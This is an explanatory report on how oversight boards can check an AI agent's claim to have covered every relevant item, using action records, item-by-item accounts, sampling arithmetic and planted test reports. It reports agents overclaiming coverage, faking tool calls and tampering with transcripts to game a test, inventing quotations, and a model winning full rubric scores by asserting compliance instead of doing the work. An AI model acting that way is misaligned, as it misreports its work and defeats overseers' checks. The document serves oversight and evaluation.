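Asking the agent what it left out is most useful when the answer names a specific omission. If the agent says it left out report 212, the board can open that report and check. The answer may be wrong, as many of GPT-5.1's proposed additions were, but checking one report takes much less time than searching 400.

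If the agent answers "no", the board learns little. The closest measured equivalent is a pass from the clinical judges, which had a likelihood ratio of about 0.99 to 1.18 across the eight designs. Those judges were reviewing notes they had not written. An agent reviewing its own summary may do worse, because it is likely to apply the same idea of relevance that led to the omission.

The board can improve the question by asking the agent to go through the reports one at a time and state whether each is relevant and where the summary covers it. This replaces one open question with 400 specific ones, much as the listing methods did. The agent could then recover a report it had skipped or lost while merging findings. It would probably still leave out a near miss it considers routine, unless the board has defined near misses as relevant.

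The clinical results suggest that even this would leave many omissions undetected. Listing the facts in a short consultation was easier than checking a note against them. The model that drew up the benchmark's fact lists recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down. But when the judge checked notes against such lists, the better method still missed 63% of the notes with an omission.

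## Which statements of completeness can be checked against a record?

The AI judges of clinical notes had to decide which facts mattered and then find each one in a reworded note. A short program can check the statement "I opened all 400 reports" against a log without doing either. If the log shows that the agent opened 310, the statement is false. Three things determine whether anyone can check a completeness statement: whether it concerns the agent's actions or the summary's contents, whether the source has a fixed list of items, and whether someone has written down what counts as relevant.

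### What would verify each kind of statement

| Statement | What would verify it | What a successful check leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A process claim over a fixed list of files: "I read all 400 reports" | The list of files and an action record | Whether the agent understood the reports, or put the relevant ones in the summary |
| A content claim over a fixed source with a written relevance standard: "The summary covers every one of the 400 reports in which someone needed medical treatment" | Applying the standard to all 400 reports and looking for the relevant ones in the summary | Whether the standard matches what the board needs to know |
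| A content claim over an open-ended source, or with no stated standard: "I have covered everything relevant" | Nothing | The whole claim |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says a claim must specify four things before an audit can begin: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For a content claim, the relevance standard replaces the policy. "Our agent is safe" and "I have covered all relevant items" do not specify enough for an audit to begin. When a claim does, the auditor reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

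*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sorts claims about an agent's run by the evidence a program would need to check them. A claim that the agent called a tool must refer to an event in the log. Skipping a required action leaves no such event, so a claim that the agent skipped one can rest on an explicit marker that the tool call is absent.

If the source is open-ended but the standard is clear, a single missed item can disprove a content claim, but nothing can confirm it. Narrowing the claim to what the agent did can make it checkable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shop online for the product that best fits a request. The agents frequently said they had searched enough, both when they succeeded and when they failed. In all 50 of its failed attempts at a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when a better one was further down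 the results. The statement "I looked at page 1 of 88" can be checked against a log, unlike a claim to have searched "enough", and it is more useful to the shopper.

### How to check a statement against the action record

For the board's 400 reports, the check has four steps:

1. **List the required items.** The board takes the list of files from its own folder, because an agent that never found a subfolder would leave its reports off the list too. A program then picks out the lines that appear in only one report. A heading such as "Description of incident" appears in all of them, so it can't show which report the agent opened.
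2. **Extract what entered the model's context.** The program collects all the text that the agent's tools returned, whether the agent opened a file, searched it or printed several at once. Filenames and commands don't count, because an agent can list 400 filenames without seeing a word of any report. If sub-agents did some of the reading, the program has to add their records, which different tools store in different ways.
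3. **Compare the two.** If none of a report's unique lines reached the context, the agent did not read it. For the other reports, the program calculates the share of unique lines that did, which distinguishes a full reading from a glance at page one.
4. **Compare the result with the statement.** Suppose that lines from 310 reports reached the agent, but only the first page of 30 of them. The record then contradicts both "I read all 400 reports" and "I read 310 reports in full", but supports "I opened 310 reports".

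Smyth and colleagues followed these steps in OverclaimBench. They needed an AI judge for the last step because agents described their coverage in ordinary prose. If the board required a list of report numbers instead, a program could do the whole check.

A successful check proves that the text reached a model. That model may have been a sub-agent, in which case the main agent may have seen only a one-line finding. The check also doesn't show that any model understood the text. For example, the record doesn't show whether a model recognised that an injury on page three makes a report relevant. Agents in OverclaimBench missed some planted defects even after reading all the evidence.

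### Why the model must not keep the record

If the model writes the record, the check only compares one of its statements with another. Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose an agent follows the policy for a whole month in one history, and in another breaks it once and leaves that action out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who has nothing else must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

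When a log is used to check a claim about reading, the danger is invented entries rather than missing ones. If the model wrote the log, it could list 400 reports after reading only 310. Agents have tried this kind of falsification. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents experimented with ways to tamper with their transcripts, which they expected a scorer to inspect. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

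The software around the agent normally writes the record, which is better than leaving it to the model. But *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. The record can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 runs had tool calls missing from the record, either for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected an invalid call, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

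Two obvious remedies did not work well:

- **Sealing the record.** Dai and colleagues gave another coding tool a hash chain, a series of linked checksums that reveals later edits, and then made the tool falsify its own record in 28 runs. The chain verified every time, because the records were already false when the tool wrote them.
- **Reading the record carefully.** The model that was best at distinguishing altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

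A second record, kept where the tool could not write to it, worked much better. It logged everything that passed between the tool and the model, every process the tool started and every file it changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. These records all came from short coding runs, so a long document review might produce more errors. The board could get a simpler second record from the server that stores the reports, if the server logs every file it sends. That log would show which reports the agent had requested, but not how much of each reached the model.

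### Making a long record readable

A reliable record may still be too long for a board member to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs beside an unmodified agent, copies its messages, tool calls and outputs, and arranges them in a graph. The bottom layer holds the records themselves. A model builds the layers above by grouping the records into pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting files or validating results. It connects these with labelled links such as "uses", "produces" and "supports", so a reviewer can trace a conclusion in the agent's report back to the files and commands behind it.

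In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported that the tests passed. The graph showed which test had checked which behaviour, and that the agent had added code to handle missing nodes only after its first version had passed.

Kim and colleagues presented two such demonstrations but did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. They call it "an audit aid rather than a source of truth", because the model that builds it can group or link records wrongly. The graph is also better suited to checking a doubtful statement in the summary than to finding an omission. No conclusion in the summary leads back to an omitted report, so the reviewer would have to start from the list of files and look for any that support nothing in the summary.

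### An item-by-item account of the 400 reports

In an item-by-item account, the agent marks every item in the source as included, merged with others or excluded, and gives a reason for each exclusion. The totals must reconcile:

included + merged + excluded = items in the source

Suppose the agent gives 24 reports their own entries, merges 12 into three entries about recurring faults and excludes 364. These add up to all 400 reports. If they added up to 399, the board would know that a report was missing. The board should also compare the report numbers, because listing one report twice could hide that another is missing.

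The account would help with the four lost reports from the original example, but not always by itself:

| How the agent lost the report | What the account might contain | What would expose the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It never opened the subfolder | No line for the report, or an invented reason for excluding it | The totals if the line is missing, or the action record if the agent invented a reason |
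| It read page one, but the injury was on page three | "Excluded: no injury" | An action record that counts lines |
| It judged a near miss to be routine | "Excluded: near miss, nobody hurt" | A board member who wants to hear about near misses |
| It dropped a sub-agent's finding when merging | "Included", or a reason for exclusion | Comparing the line with the summary and with the sub-agent's finding |

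None of these checks would reveal the error if the agent read a relevant report in full but marked it "Excluded: no injury" because it misunderstood a description of concussion. The totals would reconcile, the action record would be complete and the reason would look sensible, so only someone who opened the report could find the mistake.

A table of accepted and rejected papers can account for every paper even when some were wrongly rejected. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that human activity releases in cities, used a language model to screen papers. The researchers put 2,497 rejected papers through the same screening again and, after reading the candidates in full, recovered 25. A further audit of the rejections added 12. The model had therefore wrongly rejected 37 of the 580 papers then in the collection, or about 6%.

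*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) records the status of 56,198 web pages. The workflow sent 18,215 to in-depth review and gave the other 37,983 low priority, so every page was accounted for. A model then re-examined 300 of the low-priority pages and found a possible problem on 100. This shows that much uncertainty can remain even when the totals add up, but it doesn't give an error rate for all the low-priority pages, because the sample favoured risky ones and no human confirmed the problems.

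A program can check parts of an agent's account and block the agent from finishing until they pass. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a system in which the agent doesn't decide which answers are required. To finish, it must submit a certificate that ties each answer to particular tool outputs. The program checks that no required answer is missing, that the cited outputs exist and concern the right subject and dates, and that repeating any calculation gives the same result.

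Liu tested the system on 288 cases with deliberate faults and 36 correct ones. The program let the agent finish in all of the correct cases and none of the faulty ones. An existing completion checker accepted 252 of the faulty cases. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty cases and held back 18 correct ones. Without the check for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 certificates that lacked an answer.

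These were synthetic tasks, such as lookups and totals, with definite answers. For the board, a similar program could require a line for each of the 400 reports, but it could not check whether the agent had judged each one correctly. The reliability of its approval would also depend on whether the list of requirements was adequate and the evidence was genuine.

The account is more useful if each line includes evidence. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes a system for lawyers who examine a company's documents before a merger or acquisition. For each question about each document, the system returns an answer, an explanation and word-for-word passages with page numbers, then checks the passages against the document. The board's agent could similarly quote the sentence that led it to exclude a report. If the sentence were "No injuries at time of writing", a board member might want to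 read further.

### Two detectors that start from the source

Two detectors from November 2026 test content claims by starting from the source and looking for facts that the summary lacks.

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests one fact at a time. Suppose that a source describes nearly three quarters of primary schools as doing well. The method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and leaves the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source. If the summary repeats "three quarters", it should become noticeably less probable. If it mentions only "a large share", its probability should change less. The measure is:

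Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here *S* is the summary, *X* is the original source, *X*′ is the altered source and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested a method that scores summaries for omissions on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a given fact and the other omitted it. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across four open-weight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. Even at 0.825, the method ranks about one in six pairs wrongly. The AUROC does not give the detection rate,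 which depends on the threshold the user sets for flagging a summary.

The scores partly reflect wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source can also change the summary's probability without changing the meaning. When the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewordings from a simpler, one-replacement version of the method, its AUROC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. The board would also have to name the fact to be tested, so COVERAGE-TRACE could help confirm a suspected omission but not find one that nobody had thought of.

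*OmitEHR* automatically selects which facts to check. It was trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to recognize which sentences in a patient's record clinicians reflected in their summaries. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model checks only the top 100 against the AI's summary. The system then lists those that are missing. It therefore judges relevance by clinicians' past practice, including any bad habits.

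Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries. They did the same for a full language-model pipeline, in which a language model judged importance as well as coverage:

| | *OmitEHR* | Full language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.8 | 0.7 |
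| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

If each summary had ended with "I have covered everything clinically important", both clinicians would have had grounds to reject that statement in 24 of the 25 cases. They may have confirmed omissions too readily, because every candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context and the researchers included no false candidates. The clinicians also often disagreed, with both confirming only 71 of the 141 *OmitEHR* candidates that at least one of them confirmed.

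If *OmitEHR* lists nothing, the summary may still be incomplete. The clinicians judged only the omissions it proposed, so the study does not show how many it missed. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences included on average only 52% of those labelled as worth including, and the system never checks sentences outside the top 100. Some of the labelled sentences it leaves out probably repeat facts that are elsewhere in the record. The check costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary, so a hospital could run it routinely, but few oversight boards have thousands of past summaries to learn a standard from.

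*CARE* (2026) also scores importance and coverage separately, but it sets its thresholds on labelled examples to keep its error rate below a chosen target. This supports a more modest claim about content, with a stated error rate, rather than a claim that nothing is missing. The error-rate guarantee holds only for documents similar to the labelled ones. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the system's annotations raised the share of omissions covered during review from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

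### How to word a checkable statement

The board could ask the agent to replace "I have covered all relevant items" with something like this:

> The board's folder held 400 incident reports on 1 December. I opened all 400 and read 391 in full. The other nine, listed in the annex, have scanned attachments that I could not read, so I judged them by their main text. I counted a report as relevant if someone needed medical treatment or if equipment was out of use for more than a day. Of the 36 relevant reports, I gave 24 their own entries and merged 12 into three. I excluded the other 364, including 61 near misses. The annex gives the reason for each.

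The board can check the scope against the folder's contents, and check how much the agent opened and read against the action record. A program can compare the annex with the folder and the summary. From the relevance standard and the 61 near misses, the board can see what kinds of incident are absent before anyone opens a report, and it can start with the nine scanned attachments. That exactly 36 reports are relevant is still a claim about content, but two people can now check it by applying the same rule.

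A checkable statement is often narrower than the one it replaces. In Zhao's worked example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents in advance, which is less than a reader might have assumed from the original. The statement from the board's agent likewise covers only one folder on one day, so the board should ask whether relevant reports might be stored elsewhere.

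### Can an agent invent the details?

The detail in a statement of completeness is no reason to believe it if nobody checks it, because an agent can invent counts, reasons and report numbers as easily as it can write "all relevant items". When Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote the passages behind their answers, between 4% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material.

Details give a checker more ways to catch a false statement. The count may be wrong, the action record may not show the agent reading a listed report, or a quotation may not be in the document. Programs can check all of these with little effort. In Möller's study, a program searched for the quoted passages behind 35,998 review records and found 31,347, leaving about 13% for closer inspection. The software around the agent could also use the action record to fill in how many reports the agent opened and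 read, so that the model could not invent those numbers.

The reasons for exclusion are harder to verify, because an agent can open a report and write "no injury" without having understood it, and no log will show this. The board can find such errors only by reading all or a sample of the excluded reports itself, or by planting reports it knows are relevant. The account makes these checks simple, because the board can confirm or refute "Report 212: excluded, no injury" by reading report 212, whereas "I have covered all relevant items" doesn't identify a particular report to open.

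## How much of the source must be checked to find an omission?

A board without time to reread all 400 reports can still check some of them. What it learns depends on how many reports it reads, which ones, and whether it starts from the reports or from the summary.

### Which direction to check in

Tracing each sentence of the summary back to the reports tests its accuracy but can't reveal an omitted report. To find omissions, a board member needs to sample reports from the folder, decide whether each is relevant, and look for the relevant ones in the summary.

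Auditors choose their direction in the same way. An auditor testing whether recorded sales happened picks entries in the accounts and looks for the shipping documents, but to test whether any sales are missing, she starts with the shipping documents and looks for the entries. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that sampling recorded items cannot detect omitted ones. It suggests looking for purchases that a company never recorded as debts by sampling the payments the company made afterwards.

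*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for any filter that selects items for review. Even checking every selected item puts no useful limit on how many relevant items the filter may have missed.

People have long mistaken accuracy for completeness. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only 20% on average. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results would have looked good to anyone who checked only those.

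### The chance that a sample catches an omission

Suppose the source has *N* reports, the summary omits *m* relevant ones, and a checker reads *n* reports chosen at random. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *m*, *n*) of them contain no omitted report, so:

P(the sample contains at least one omission) = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

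With 400 reports, four omissions and 60 checks, 340 reports go unread. The first omitted report is among them with probability 340/400. If it is, the second is among the other unread reports with probability 339/399, and so on:

(340 × 339 × 338 × 337) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) = 0.52

The sample therefore misses all four omissions 52% of the time and catches at least one 48% of the time.

| Relevant reports omitted | Chance that 60 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
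|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 380 |
| 4 | 48% | about 210 |
| 20 | 96% | 55 |

Checking a modest sample of the source will expose a summary that leaves out a lot, but finding a single omission takes almost as much work as reading everything. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) reach the same conclusion about audits of private datasets in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, an audit will select at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but will select a single bad item only 10% of the time.

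Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an auditor who wants to rule out *m* or more omissions must check a number of rejected items roughly proportional to the size of the rejected pile divided by *m*, even if she chooses each item based on what she has already found. Halving *m* roughly doubles the number of items she must check.

The formula also holds only if the checker recognises every omission she reads. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor can examine a document and overlook the error in it. Vets have the same problem when they test a shipment of animals for disease, because a test can miss an infected animal. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives a version of the formula that allows for imperfect tests. If the board's checker recognises only half of the omissions she reads, her chance of finding at least one of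 the four falls from 48% to 27%. Even if she read all 400 reports, she would miss all four about 6% of the time.

### A clean sample compared with the statement

A careful check of 60 reports will always find no omissions if the summary is complete, and will find none 52% of the time if four relevant reports are missing. Finding none therefore favours "complete" over "four omitted" by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A board that had thought the two equally likely should then put the probability of a complete summary at 66%.

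An explicit claim of full coverage in OverclaimBench also had a ratio of at most 1.9, and probably less. The claim concerned only whether the agent had opened every file. Reading 60 reports takes longer than reading the agent's claim, but the sample's ratio follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Checking more reports also adds evidence, but asking the agent again adds little. If the board checks another 60 reports and finds no omissions, the ratio rises to 4.2. After 180 clean checks, it is about 11.

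### The rule of three and what a low rate can hide

The board may not have a particular number of omissions in mind. It can instead ask how high the omission rate could be, given that the sample was clean. If a proportion *p* of the reports are omissions, *n* random checks will all be clean with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

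This is the rule of three. If *n* checks find no omissions, the board can be 95% confident that the omission rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

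If 60 checks find no omissions, the limit is 3/60, or 5%, which is 20 of 400 reports. If the summary included 36 relevant reports and omitted 20, it would have missed more than a third of the relevant ones. The same limit allows a larger share of the relevant items to be missed when relevant items are rarer. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so the filter could still have missed half of the relevant items.

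Grossman and Cormack imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably none did, but finding none is consistent with up to 57,000 diagnoses across the country. They conclude that sampling can't give a reasonable estimate of something very rare.

The rate also counts all omissions equally, although one missing report may matter more than the other 399 together. If that report describes a fire alarm that failed, a random sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including it. A board that needs to know about every failed alarm should search all 400 reports for them.

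### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face the board's problem on a much larger scale. In American lawsuits, each side must search its own records and hand over what is relevant, and the other side can't see what was left behind. A common check is the elusion test, in which the searching side reads a random sample of the documents it set aside as irrelevant to estimate the elusion rate, the share of those documents that are in fact relevant.

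In 2023, Favro ruled on one such test as a court-appointed special master in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius, a company in a patent case against O2COOL, had repeated its email searches and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The set-aside pile later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant, nearly ten times as many as Deal Genius had just produced. Because the estimate rests on only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 2,000.

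O2COOL then asked for one more search, which added two people's names to an earlier query. It found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents from a further search. The order was sensible, but the result isn't evidence that anyone drew the sample badly, because a random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28. The targeted search found them because O2COOL knew what to look for.

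Grossman and Cormack say that an elusion rate conveys no useful information by itself. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. Judging a review requires comparing the number of relevant documents it missed with the number it found, which gives recall, the share of relevant documents it found.

An order by a federal magistrate judge, Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, sets out how to estimate recall when software has done part of the review. Grossman was the special master in the case. A lawyer who knows the subject reads 3,000 documents: 500 that the review found relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The documents are mixed together, and the lawyer isn't told which group each came from, since knowing this could influence her judgment. The results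 are then scaled up to the full size of each group:

recall = relevant found / (relevant found + relevant rejected + relevant never read)

Under the order, an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't by itself prove that the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important and whether they add anything new.

The board could run a similar test. Suppose its summary draws on 36 reports, all relevant, and leaves out 364. A checker reads 60 of the 364 and finds one that the summary should have included. At that rate, there would be about six omissions among the 364, and recall would be 36/42, or 86%. But the sample is so small that the number of omissions could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 30, which would put recall between 55% and 97%.

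### Passages that the summary never draws on

A summary can mention a report and still leave out the most important thing in it, so the board may want to run the elusion test on individual passages. The agent would have to cite the passage behind each sentence of its summary. The set-aside pile would then be every passage it didn't cite.

Suppose the 400 reports contain 4,000 paragraphs and the summary cites 200. The checker reads 100 of the other 3,800 and finds two with relevant facts that are missing from the summary. This suggests that there are about 76 such paragraphs, which is a lot compared with the 200 cited. Before counting a fact as omitted, she must search the whole summary for it, because the agent may have taken it from another paragraph. Several uncited paragraphs may also repeat the same missing fact, so there may be far fewer than 76 omissions.

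Checking the paragraphs that the summary doesn't cite would be a good way to catch reports that the agent only partly read. If the agent mentioned a report but missed the injury described on page three, checking only that the summary included the report would reveal nothing wrong, but the page-three paragraph would be among those left uncited.

### Planted items

A board could also test the agent by planting 20 realistic reports that clearly meet its relevance standard and counting how many appear in the summary. If the agent reports a proportion *r* of such items, it will report all 20 with probability *r*^20. This is below 5% whenever *r* is below 86%, so if all 20 appear, the board can be 95% confident that the agent reports at least 86% of items like these. If one is missing, the board can be equally confident only that the agent reports at least 78%. To show a rate of at least 95% with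 the same confidence, the board would have to plant 59 items and find all of them in the summary.

Planting relevant items can reveal more than sampling for the same effort. If the agent reports at least 86% of relevant items and its summary includes 36 real ones, the folder probably contains no more than about 42, so at most about six are missing. If a random sample of 60 reports turned up no omissions, as many as about 20 could still be missing. Planting does better because every planted item is relevant. If 40 of the 400 real reports are relevant, a random sample of 60 would include only about six of them.

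These figures apply to real omissions only if the planted reports are as hard to find as the real ones. Twenty reports with "serious injury" in the title would show only that the agent can find obvious cases. The board should hide some injuries on later pages and in subfolders, and include near misses if it considers them relevant. The board can still plant only the kinds of incident it has thought of.

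Before using their planted defects in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each defect when it reviewed only the relevant files, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every file they had listed as evidence was necessary. The board could run the first of these checks on its own planted reports. If a model can't recognise an incident as relevant even when it reads that report alone, missing it in a folder of 400 is weak evidence of how thoroughly the model searched.

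The agent must also be unable to recognise the planted reports as a test. If they share a writing style or creation date, or have incident numbers out of sequence, the agent might treat them differently from the rest. Smyth and colleagues consider awareness of being tested a major threat to safety tests in general, and kept their prompts neutral to reduce it.

Planting also creates work, because the board must remove the invented incidents from the summary before anyone acts on them. If the summary has a length limit, the invented incidents may have displaced real ones, so it is safer to run the agent again on the original folder. The planting test then indicates how the agent usually performs on that folder, but the new summary could still be worse.

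### Checking the riskiest reports first

Random sampling makes sense when the board has no idea where the omissions are, but the board often has some idea. In OverclaimBench, agents rarely reported a planted defect unless they had read all the evidence for it. Omissions are therefore most likely to involve reports that the agent skipped or skimmed, and an action record can identify those reports.

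Suppose the record shows that the agent didn't fully read 80 of the 400 reports. The board spends 48 of its 60 checks on those and 12 on the other 320. The benefit depends on where the four omissions are:

| Location of the four omissions | Random sample of 60 | 48 checks on the 80 risky reports, 12 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Three in the risky group, one elsewhere | 48% | 94% |
| All four elsewhere | 48% | 14% |

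If the board is right about the risk, it nearly doubles its chance of finding an omission with no extra reading, but if it is wrong, it does much worse than it would with a random sample. An agent can read a report of a near miss in full and still judge it routine, so the board shouldn't check only unread reports.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. According to the standard, dividing the remaining items into groups of similar items can reduce the number of checks. The board could have someone read all 80 risky reports and sample the other 320. It could also group the exclusions by the reason the agent gave and sample from each group, so that the sample was certain to include some near misses.

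### When omissions cluster

Omissions are rarely scattered at random. For example, an agent that never opens a subfolder omits everything in it. The 48% figure still holds as long as the checker chooses reports at random, because four omissions in one folder are then as likely to be caught as four spread across the collection.

Clustered omissions are easier to miss if the checker reads reports in blocks. Suppose the 400 reports are in 20 folders of 20, and she reads three whole folders because that is easier than drawing 60 separate reports. If all four omissions are in one folder, she has only a 15% chance of finding them. Reading the first 60 reports is worse if the agent worked through them in order and skimmed towards the end.

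The board should draw the sample itself, after the agent has delivered the summary, so that nobody can arrange the omissions to escape the check. It should also keep the first sample it draws. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if someone with 1,000 items, ten of them bad, secretly draws five samples of 100 and shows only the best, the chance that the sample shown contains no bad items rises from 35% to 88%.

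Because omissions cluster, the others are easier to find once the board has found one. If the missing report was in a subfolder that the agent never opened, someone should read the whole subfolder. If the agent dismissed a near miss as routine, the board can go through all 61 near misses that the agent excluded.

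## How can a statement of completeness be exploited?

A convincing statement of completeness gives readers a reason not to spend time sampling the source, so a false one benefits anyone who wants an incomplete summary to look complete. Developers who reward reports for looking complete can unintentionally train a model to make false claims of completeness. People who want to hide a fact can also leave it out of the summary and rely on the statement to keep readers from looking for it.

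### Full marks for an answer that described itself

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A program can grade answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. For open-ended questions, the grader is often an AI judge with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points determine the reward.

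In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing small models for this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model imitated complete answers written by a larger "teacher" model that could see the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both kinds of model then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

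One science question required a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned model's answer only described a derivation, but it included statements that it presented each step, covered the full derivation and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer 1.000. The distilled model's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648. The fine-tuned model's answer also included a statement that it was at least 7,000 words long, which is more text than the judge's context window would normally hold.

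The researchers searched for this kind of language in answers produced after 600 training steps. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims:

| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
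| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The fine-tuned model lost about half its reward once the judge stopped crediting claims. By then, training was also unlikely to correct the problem. The method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, but for 41.2% of the questions, all eight of the fine-tuned model's answers got full marks on the rubric. On those questions, the rubric score could not steer training toward answers with real content.

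Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the habit began with the teacher model, which they had prompted to maximise its score. If its answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content, the smaller model could have learned the claims, and reinforcement learning could have amplified them. In another run, they prompted the teacher only for a complete answer, and the fine-tuned model learned a different shortcut, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and received all 30 points. Late in that run, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

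The size of the effect varied. In the study's final comparison, a different judge had to quote support for its decisions, and models trained by the fine-tuning method still scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the science questions. The models were small, and the researchers chose the judge partly for its speed. The study shows that an AI judge can reward a completeness statement in place of the work, but it can't show how often the graders used to train the largest models do so.

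### Why claiming pays

A simple model explains why training can favour a false claim. Suppose that a report which looks complete earns a reward of 1. Reading everything costs the agent *c*, perhaps because it leaves less time for the rest of the task. An agent that skips some of the reading can admit this and earn *a*, or it can claim full coverage. The grader catches a false claim with probability *d*, and the agent then receives a penalty of *p* instead of the reward. The average rewards are:

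- reading everything: 1 − *c*
- admitting a gap: *a*
- claiming full coverage falsely: 1 − *d*(1 + *p*)

A grader that sees only the report will rarely catch a false claim of completeness. If an accepted claim earns a reward of 1, and the grader catches 5% of false claims and withholds the reward for them, a false claim earns 0.95 on average. If reading everything reduces the reward by 0.1, an honest claim earns 0.9, and if admitting to an incomplete reading earns 0.5, the false claim is the best-rewarded option. The agent produces varied reports and training reinforces the ones that earned most, so this shapes its behaviour even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

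Complete work pays best, and an admission pays better than a false claim, only if:

*c* < 1 − *a* < *d*(1 + *p*)

If reading reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, a developer could set the reward for admitting to skipped reading at 0.85. To make a false claim of completeness worse for the agent than an admission, the grader would have to catch more than 15% of false claims if it only withheld the reward, or more than 5% if it also imposed a penalty of 2. If the reward for an admission were above 0.9, the agent would do best to skip the reading and admit it.

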